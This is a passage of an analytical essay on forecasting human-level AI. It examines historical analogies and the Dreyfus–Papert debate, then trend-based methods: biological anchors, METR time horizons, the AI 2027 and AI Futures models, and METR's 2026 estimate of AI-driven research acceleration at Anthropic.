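Suppose there are eight stages between a method's first success and human-level AI. A forecaster gives the method a 20% chance of getting through all of them and an 80% chance of getting stuck at one. Each stage the method passes rules out one place it might have got stuck, so the chance of success rises. How much it rises depends on where the forecaster expected the obstacles to be. The middle column below spreads the 80% evenly over the eight stages, while the right-hand column puts 66 percentage points on the last stage and 2 on each of the others.

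| Stages passed | Chance of reaching the goal, obstacles spread evenly | Chance of reaching the goal, main obstacle at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | 22% |
| 7 | 67% | 23% |

Two people can therefore watch the same progress, reason correctly and reach very different conclusions. Bar-Hillel thought the hard problems in translation were still ahead, as in the right-hand column. Armer had no reason to expect an obstacle at one point rather than another, which is closer to the middle column. The tree is more extreme than either, because we know in advance that the climb will end at the top.

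### Thirty metres and 24 doublings

The moon is about 384,400 kilometres away on average. A person at the top of a 30-metre tree has covered less than a ten-millionth of the distance. That sounds hopeless, but the fraction covered says little about the time remaining unless we also know how the height is growing. Suppose the climber reaches 30 metres in the first year and then continues in one of three ways:

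| After the first year | Height in year 2 | Height in year 3 | Height in year 10 | Reaches the moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs another 30 metres each year | 60 m | 90 m | 300 m | After about 13 million years |
| Doubles the height each year | 60 m | 120 m | 15 km | In year 25 |
| Gains half as much as the year before | 45 m | 53 m | Just under 60 m | Never |

A climber who started 30 metres up a tree and kept doubling that height would reach the moon after about 24 doublings. After 12, the climber would be 123 kilometres up, only 0.03% of the way. But a tree climber couldn't double their height even twice, because that would take them to 120 metres, which is taller than any known living tree. The dispute about AI is over whether its growth will stop in the same way, and its progress so far can't settle that.

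A method can also keep producing real improvements forever without reaching its goal, even if it never hits a hard stop like the top of a tree. Dreyfus asked whether AI might instead resemble an object approaching the speed of light, which can always go slightly faster, though each gain is harder than the last. The bottom row of the table shows the same pattern.

Steady doubling isn't enough either if the wrong thing is doubling. Climbing 30 metres takes about 294 joules per kilogram, and leaving the Earth takes about 62.5 million. Measured by energy, the climber has done about five millionths of the job, which is 60 times the share measured by distance to the Moon. By both measures, the climber is no closer to having a rocket. The same problem may affect the measured doubling times for AI, because a machine could improve on schedule at the tasks researchers measure without acquiring everything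 that AGI requires.

### The flood and the lake

People who expect machines to reach human level use analogies in which slow progress eventually reaches its goal. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) imagines human abilities as a landscape and computer performance as water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are high peaks. People find the abilities at the peaks easy because they were important for survival for so long. The water began to cover the lowlands about half a century before Moravec wrote, and had reached the foothills by 1998. He expected it to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

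The flood analogy, like the tree analogy, assumes its conclusion. It supposes that the water will keep rising until it covers everything, and that computing power alone is enough to reach every height. But Moravec also estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. The human retina performs roughly a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Moravec expected home computers to have that much power before 2030.

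Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov with the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought this supported the estimate because Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But Moravec gave no independent evidence for that efficiency, so the check is weak.

Machines haven't mastered skills in quite the order Moravec's landscape implied. He drew social interaction as a peak, along with locomotion and hand-eye coordination. By 2025 a language model could pass for a person in a five-minute text conversation, while robots were still far clumsier than people at most manual work. Text conversation is only part of social interaction, but machines managed it early enough to suggest that Moravec was partly guessing at the heights.

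Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013) presents the journalist Kevin Drum's lake analogy as a version of Ray Kurzweil's chessboard, on which each square holds twice as many grains as the one before. In Drum's version, someone fills an empty lake with an amount of water that keeps doubling. The lake looks almost empty for decades, then fills very quickly. Seven doublings before the end, it is less than 1% full.

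In *Your Brain = Lake Michigan*, Wood (2013) reports that Drum used Lake Michigan to represent the brain. Drum put the brain's computing power at 10 petaflops, or 10 quadrillion calculations per second, matched that number to the lake's volume in fluid ounces, and expected the average computer to reach that power by 2025. The match is rough, since the lake holds about 17 times that many fluid ounces. But if the water keeps doubling, a 17-fold error adds only about four doublings. This is why people who argue from doubling aren't much troubled by uncertainty about the brain's computing power.

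The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) quotes Drum's summary of the history, in which computers went from a trillionth of a brain's power to a billionth, a millionth and then a thousandth. Getting from a trillionth to a thousandth takes about 30 doublings, and reaching a whole brain takes about 10 more. On this view, computers in 2013 had covered a tenth of one percent of the distance, but three-quarters of the time needed had passed, assuming a constant pace.

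Drum's later dates show how much depends on that pace. In Mother Jones (2017), he expected visible progress toward AI around 2025, a tenth of a brain's power a decade later, and full human-level AI a decade after that. Going from a tenth to the whole in ten years means doubling about every three years. Elsewhere in the same article he wrote of doubling every couple of years, which would make the last step take less than seven. (Progress was visible earlier than he expected, since language models were surprising experts by 2022.)

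Drum also tried to answer the objection that the doubling would stop. He argued that even if ordinary chips stopped improving, engineers would build specialised ones, connect more of them together and write better software. Google said that its new machine-learning chip was up to 30 times faster than an Intel processor at that work. This is a reasonable case for expecting more computing power, but the lake analogy works only if a lack of computing power is what has held AI back. By Drum's own estimate, the fastest computer of 2017 already had about the power of a human brain. He acknowledged that it was far from being AI, and that its design might not suit emulating a mind.

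### Aircraft and rockets

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI to flight. In his analogy, the research that began in 1956 produced balloons, kites and gliders, and about a decade before he wrote, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) made powered aircraft possible. Aircraft changed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects current AI to have effects on that scale. But he thinks it won't reach human-level intelligence, just as a century of improvements to aircraft wouldn't get anyone to the moon. Someone will have to invent the equivalent of rockets, which share some technology with aircraft but work on different principles.

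This analogy is better than the tree in one respect, because it separates how useful a technology is from how far it can go, so the commercial success of AI doesn't count against it. Brooks also uses it to explain why he won't give a confident date. We don't know how deep our "gravity well" is, meaning how hard human-level intelligence will be to reach even with the right kind of technology. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. The mathematics supports this, because the speed needed for orbit would double, and the ratio of a rocket's fuelled mass to its empty mass grows exponentially with the speed it must reach. Doubling the speed squares the ratio, so a rocket that needs 20 to 1 here would need 400 to 1 there. Brooks says that two hundred years ago nobody could have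 argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would get us to the moon.

Brooks admits that he looked for an analogy to fit beliefs he already held. The analogy explains his view well, but it gives no evidence that deep learning is like an aircraft and no way to tell when researchers have moved on to rockets. Since 2020 they have trained language models to reason at length and to work as agents, which could count as either a better aircraft or a new kind of vehicle. Without a rule set in advance, a supporter of the analogy could wait to see whether a system reaches the goal before calling it an aircraft or a rocket.

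A commenter on the post objected that the space between the Earth and the moon is empty, while there is a lot between current AI and human-level AI. Developers can build systems with parts of a mind, which may be useful and may teach us what a mind is. The commenter suggested comparing AI to the synthesis of organic molecules, which people once thought required a vital force. Chemists made more and more complicated pieces of living things without needing a single leap. The commenter conceded that useful intermediate systems can encourage people to build longer ladders when they should be working on parts for the rocket.

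Intermediate stages matter to the forecast. Someone trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree has nothing to stand on above the treetop, so observers would see no partial success between the tree and the moon. If AI has many intermediate stages, researchers can see whether a method gets through them, and each stage it passes is at least a little evidence about the next. The last stage could still contain most of the difficulty.

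### Papert's objections

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote the most detailed early reply to Dreyfus. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is often abusive, but several of its objections apply to anyone who claims that a method is near the limit of what it can do.

One objection is that Dreyfus asked yes-or-no questions about matters of degree. "Can computers play chess?" has no useful yes-or-no answer, because some computers can play to some standard. Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess. Papert later arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, which beat him easily. A newsletter printed the game next to Dreyfus's claim, and Dreyfus complained that he had been stating a fact about the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

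Papert thought this left Dreyfus with a dilemma. Dreyfus could say that Greenblatt's program wasn't significant because it hadn't won the world championship. But then the boundary he had described as near was beyond what most people can do, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence weren't deluding themselves. Or he could admit that the program was significant, but then his way of locating the boundary had failed within about two years.

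Papert also objected that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking whether one with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Dreyfus thought computers could manage checkers but not chess, because the number of possible continuations in chess grows too fast. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess, so looking *n* moves ahead means considering 7ⁿ or 30ⁿ sequences. Both numbers soon become too large to search. Looking 20 moves ahead in checkers means considering about 8 × 10¹⁶ sequences, which would take around 2,500 years at a million a second.

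Chess is harder by this measure, but only by degree. With a computer a million times as fast, a program that considers every legal move can look about seven moves further ahead in checkers and four further in chess. Later events supported Papert on this point. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and looked an average of fourteen half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn). According to Moravec, chess programs rose steadily from a beginner's rating in 1956 to a world champion's in 1997, thanks to a few good ideas, better stored knowledge and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore.

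Papert's third complaint was that Dreyfus had no measure of the "stagnation" he described. Most of Dreyfus's examples came from a 1963 anthology of early papers, and someone who reads little later work is likely to see early success followed by nothing. Work on specialised technical problems can also look like stagnation to an outsider, as Papert illustrated with aviation. Dreyfus had pointed out that print-reading machines were still limited in 1965, although experts had expected them soon when flight to the moon was still science fiction. Papert answered that the moon project had 10,000 times the research budget, and that by 1968 a buyer could choose among several dozen kinds of print reader.

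Papert suggested asking what kind of barrier was blocking progress. He used the term "Turing barriers" for limits that no finite machine can overcome. Theory barriers come from what researchers don't yet know, economic barriers from a lack of money and machines, and people barriers from a shortage of talented researchers. Only Turing barriers are permanent; progress can stop for years at any of the others and then resume.

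Moravec calculates that from 1960 to 1990 the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS, while computer power in general grew a hundred thousandfold. Funding was tight, and researchers shared computing power among more groups or bought cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and machines began to read text and recognise speech. If Moravec is right, three decades of slow progress revealed little about the limits of AI. But refuting a claim about those limits doesn't justify predicting human-level AI soon, because on his account the power available to each program stayed flat for another 22 years after Papert's memo.

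### Dreyfus's four areas in 2026

Unlike Brooks, Dreyfus said where the limit was. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and assessed each one.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | Verdict in 1965 | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Machines can do it |
| II. Non-formal | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | Out of reach of digital computers | Machines can do all three examples, but are weaker at open-ended judgement |
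| III. Simple formal | Nim, checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable | Machines can do it |
| IV. Complex formal | Chess, go, proofs in mathematics with no general decision procedure | Programmable only to a small extent | Machines beat the best players and prove major theorems |

Of the four verdicts, only the two favourable ones were right. The verdict on Area IV had clearly failed by the 1990s, given Deep Blue's victory and a 1996 proof that Moravec reports, in which a program called EQP settled an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, which had a twentieth of the power he estimated was needed to match the retina. Mother Jones recounts that by 2017 a computer had also beaten the world's highest-ranked go player.

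Area II was the centre of Dreyfus's case. He argued that a computer needs explicit, unambiguous information, which everyday life doesn't supply. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past performance, but the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner might also matter. Nobody can list every such fact in advance. Language has a related problem, because the meaning of each word depends on the words around it, whose meanings are just as unsettled. A program that had to know the meanings of the surrounding words before it could interpret any word would have nowhere to start.

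Language models avoid the circle because they don't have to work out the meaning of any one word first. They represent each piece of text as a long list of numbers and adjust the lists together, over many steps, based on the surrounding text. Programmers don't have to list the relevant facts either, since the model learns many of them in training. Dreyfus identified a real difficulty for programs made of handwritten rules, but he wrongly attributed it to digital computers in general.

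Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle get round the problem by simulating another physical information-processing system, even the brain. He thought this useless in practice because nobody knew the equations describing the brain, and solving even the simplest of them would take far too long. Neural networks run on digital computers but don't need those equations, since they are only loosely modelled on the brain.

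Computers reached the goal in different ways in chess and translation. In chess, faster machines and some better ideas improved search, a method that looked hopeless in 1965, until it beat the champion. Dreyfus had noticed that programs without human-like rules of thumb did at least as well as programs with them. In translation, the mechanical dictionaries of the 1950s didn't develop into good translators. Drum describes how Google's translations improved sharply, almost overnight, in late 2016, when the company switched to a new machine-learning method. Bar-Hillel was right that the early method wouldn't produce good translations, but anyone who inferred that computers never would was wrong.

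### What a defender can still say

In 2021, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed the first-step fallacy among the reasons for overconfidence about AI. She doesn't have to defend Dreyfus's boundary. Someone who defends Dreyfus today can drop his claims about language and digital computers and keep the weaker argument that success so far doesn't guarantee success on the remaining problems.

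The history of translation supports this argument. If researchers had to replace their methods to get this far, they may have to do so again, and forecasters can't use the rate of improvement under the current method to predict when somebody will find the next one. An optimist can reply that researchers have found new methods before and now have AI to help them look. That is a reason to expect progress to continue, but not a basis for predicting a date.

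A defender can also argue that the remaining difficulty comes mostly at the end, as in the right-hand column of the eight-stage example. AI is still weaker on work that requires judgement, and if judgement is a separate ability that current training doesn't produce, further gains on tasks with checkable answers are weak evidence about AGI. But this argument is harder to make than it was in 1965. Translation, conversation and recognising varied patterns were supposed to be beyond the boundary, and the machines that crossed it weren't built specially for each task. Someone who had spread the possible obstacles evenly across the stages would have become much more optimistic by now, and anyone who had put nearly all of them at the last stage should explain why.

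Papert's dilemma also applies to today's defenders of these analogies. If they say that current methods are close to their limit, they should name tasks that those methods won't be able to do. Dreyfus named such tasks unusually clearly, so we can say sixty years later that he was wrong about Area II.

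## Extending trend lines to human-level AI

A forecaster can estimate when AI will reach human level by assuming that progress continues at its present pace. This requires choosing something to measure, estimating how fast it is growing, and deciding what value counts as human level. If the measure is now *X*, human level is *H*, and the measure doubles every *D* months, AI would reach human level in *D* × log₂(*H*/*X*) months.

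All four steps were easy in Kurzweil's chess forecast because he had a long record of ratings to extend and the champion's rating as a target. For AGI, no measure covers all the abilities that matter, and nobody knows what value of any measure would be enough.

The forecast date is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in *H* or *X*. Getting *H* or *X* wrong by a factor of two moves the date by only one doubling time, while the same error in the doubling time makes the whole wait wrong by a factor of two.

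### Biological anchors

The best-known trend forecast of the early 2020s left *H* enormously uncertain. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra measured progress by the computation used to train a model, and used biology to estimate how much would be enough. The lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs in its first 32 years, which is about 10²⁴ operations if it performs about 10¹⁵ a second. The highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Other anchors, based on training a neural network of roughly the brain's size, fell in between.

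Those two extremes are more than 56 doublings apart, so the choice between them still matters on a logarithmic scale. Cotra spread probability across the anchors, projected falling prices, rising budgets and better algorithms, and arrived at a median of about 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and AI systems use computing power so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. The brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, is likewise no guide to when AGI will arrive. The amount of computing power an AI needs depends on its algorithms, including ones that nobody has invented yet. This is a strong objection to treating any anchor as a best guess, but a weaker objection to treating the evolutionary anchor as a rough upper limit, which is one way Cotra used it.

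It is too early to check the 2050 date, but Cotra had moved it to about 2040 by 2022. One input, the rate of improvement in algorithms, turned out to be too slow. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the halving took about eight months.

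### METR's time horizons

METR times people on the same tasks that it gives to AI, which avoids relying on biology. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method it used until late 2026. It had about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of work. METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they could, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then attempted every task several times, and METR marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

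AI systems generally fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, which implies a β of about 0.86. With that β, a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would complete about three-quarters of eight-hour tasks and a quarter of hundred-hour tasks.

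A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks close to that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for somebody new to the work, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who already knows the project might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

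Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the best model then had a horizon of around 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow about tenfold a year instead of a little over threefold. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

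Time horizon estimates for individual models are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. One cause is a shortage of long tasks. The task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

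The fitted curve can also give strange results. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures had flattened the curve and lengthened the estimate. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the horizon to about seven hours.

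Most of this has a fairly small effect on the date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. By the formula, a factor of 2.3 moves the date by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR found stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, their times would be too short for an ordinary professional, and horizons would be growing faster than measured.

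The choice of starting year matters much more. The doubling times below come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last column uses each one to project growth from 27 hours to a 2,000-hour work year.

| Models included | Doubling time | Wait from 27 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 40 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 27 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 18 months |

The mix of tasks matters as well. With the previous, smaller set, the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days.

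A doubling may not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI systems varies with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but climbed steadily on either side. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models were crossing the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years was probably easier to achieve. But the easy stretch can't explain the speed since then. On METR's revised estimates, horizons rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Horizons therefore doubled every 3.7 months, entirely above the easy stretch.

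To use the faster rate, a forecaster needs some idea of what caused it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to the revised estimates, credits reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies initially used little of their computing power for RL. A hypothetical company that raised RL's share from 1% to 50% would increase the computing power used for RL fiftyfold without buying more chips, but it could do that only once. The post therefore forecast that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026, when horizons were still growing about tenfold a year.

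Short-range forecasts from the trend have held up reasonably well. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of something between 15 and 40. Opus 4.6 came out a few weeks later, and by March Cotra thought the guess much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to it after all. (The comparison is rough, because METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, and the old set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.)

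### Is a work year the right threshold?

Going from 27 hours to a work year of 2,000 hours takes about 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would get there in about 22 months, or around September 2028. If each takes seven months, it would get there in mid-2030. The choice of a work year is hard to justify, though, and other thresholds are just as natural.

| Task length that stands for human level | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
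|---|---|---|
| A month's work (167 hours) | 9 months | 18 months |
| A year's work (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 43 months |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 42 months | 81 months |

A month might be a long enough threshold for human-level AI, because people rarely carry out a year's work as a single task. They do a few weeks of it, look at the results and plan again, so an AI that could reliably manage a month might be able to manage a year in the same way. The threshold might instead need to be a whole career, because some of what experts know takes decades to learn on the job, and a system that starts every task fresh may need some other way to acquire it.

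The required success rate also matters, because nobody would give important work to an employee who failed half the time. If 80% horizons are still about five times shorter than 50% horizons, requiring 80% success adds 2.3 doublings, or eight months at the current pace. If the same curve relating success rate to task length holds up to 99%, a system with a 27-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of only about eight minutes at 99%, and closing that gap would take 28 months. The 99% estimate is an extrapolation and may be badly off. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

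Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who have relied most on time horizons, say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it's unclear what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, and "even unclear whether any finite value would". An AI that could do everything a human engineer does would succeed as often as the engineer at tasks of any length. Its measured success might never fall to 50%, and then it would have no 50% horizon. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate always stays finite, so either full automation comes at some finite horizon that nobody can identify in advance, or the doublings have to speed up before it arrives.

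### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, research speeds up, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. One of the two forecasting methods behind the scenario extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. In many of its simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

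That assumption was a main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, who later found the error in the LEAP survey. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take *D*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*D*, months. With *D* at 3.6, horizons become infinite in 36 months, whether they start from 27 hours or 27 seconds. The forecast date therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve and hardly depends on how capable AI is today, and titotal found little support for that shape in theory or past data.

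The modellers reasoned that later doublings could well be easier, because going from one-year to two-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. That justifies some bend in the line, but not the 10% figure. METR had compared curves using models from 2019 to March 2025, and steady doubling fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR didn't use an S-shaped curve either, because early growth on such a curve looks exponential, and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The data are little help in predicting which way the line will eventually bend.

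Around the end of 2025 the team replaced the original forecast with the AI Futures Model, and in early 2026 they predicted that coding would be automated around 2030 or later. The new model simulates AI development using "effective compute", which is training computing power multiplied by improvements in algorithms. It also accounts for AI speeding up the research that produces those improvements. At first the model still used time horizons to set how much effective compute an "automated coder" would require. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

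In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set that amount. One uses revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses how much AI already speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the second, the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate, and the forecast date is when the speed-up reaches 20-fold. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present speed-up of 2-fold and a doubling time of five months. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

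Nobody agrees on the present speed-up, however. METR's experiment with developers gave 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put it at 4 on average in an April 2026 survey, and Lifland and colleagues suspect them of overestimating. Treating each number as the August value and leaving the other inputs alone gives these dates:

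| Present speed-up | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's range | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's range | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |

All three ways of setting the threshold gave similar dates in the full model, and its makers found this somewhat encouraging. Their own forecasts were still far apart. These assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

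| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who built a model together and looked at the same data gave median dates more than two years apart, and their 90% dates differed by as much as four decades. At the time, they judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

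### METR's study of Anthropic

The evidence that changed their minds came in November. METR had spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with employees and a review of internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

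METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an internal Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

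Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who trusts METR has good reason to take the estimate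 seriously, but it is expert testimony supported by one large published measurement, and the redacted material includes the reasons for the 80%.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace would require a much bigger boost to the researchers themselves. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study.) Effective compute grows through both more hardware and better algorithms, and AI researchers mainly speed up progress on algorithms. If each contributes half of the growth and hardware continues as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

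Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so speeding it up two- to threefold takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that the boost to labour is now around tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

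The agreement between those two numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra says her estimate could easily be several times higher or lower, and the staff reports have the same problem as the April survey. The argument still shows that a twofold acceleration, if AI really caused it, is a bigger change than it sounds.

How close this is to a danger point depends partly on definitions. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" research, to roughly double the fastest earlier sustained pace. The company told investors that it might soon meet this threshold, while Cotra thinks, based on the evidence, that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had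 already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### The November move to 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. (Simple ways of taking 80% of a doubling give 1.7 to 1.8.) Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. They responded by moving their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would rather rely on than any human research staff, to 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

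They got there by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

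Requiring the runs to also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the February date later, since that implies slower growth in between. But the methods aren't independent, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. If Anthropic's acceleration turned out to be 1.3-fold, several of these dates would move later together.

The first method keeps only the runs that match the measurement, so it assumes the measurement is right and relies on the few runs that were least typical of the model. But when a model gives under 4% to something that then seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose someone believed the 4%, and thought METR would report a speed-up like this 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, that person should now give the speed-up a 25% chance of being real. Anyone who now accepts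 it must have trusted the model less than 4% suggests, or trusted METR more than the person in this example does. Both would be reasonable, and Lifland and colleagues say they are still looking for where the model went wrong. They rushed the post out because of its urgency and warned that it might contain errors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the overall picture and emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) This is some evidence against a slowdown, since a bottleneck was the obvious reason to expect one. But the acceleration is only about a year old, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might start to matter only when AI produces far more ideas than anyone can test.

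### Work that nobody can score automatically

Every trend in this method depends on someone being able to tell whether the AI succeeded. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, and METR's time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers. Dates based on them will be too early if AI improves more slowly at other kinds of tasks.

AI may improve faster at tasks where success is easy to check. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which a computer can easily supply when code has to pass tests or a proof has to be valid. Success is much harder to judge when choosing a research direction, because the results may take a year to arrive and may never clearly show whether the choice was right. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, but there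 was too little earlier data on that measure to rule out an acceleration.

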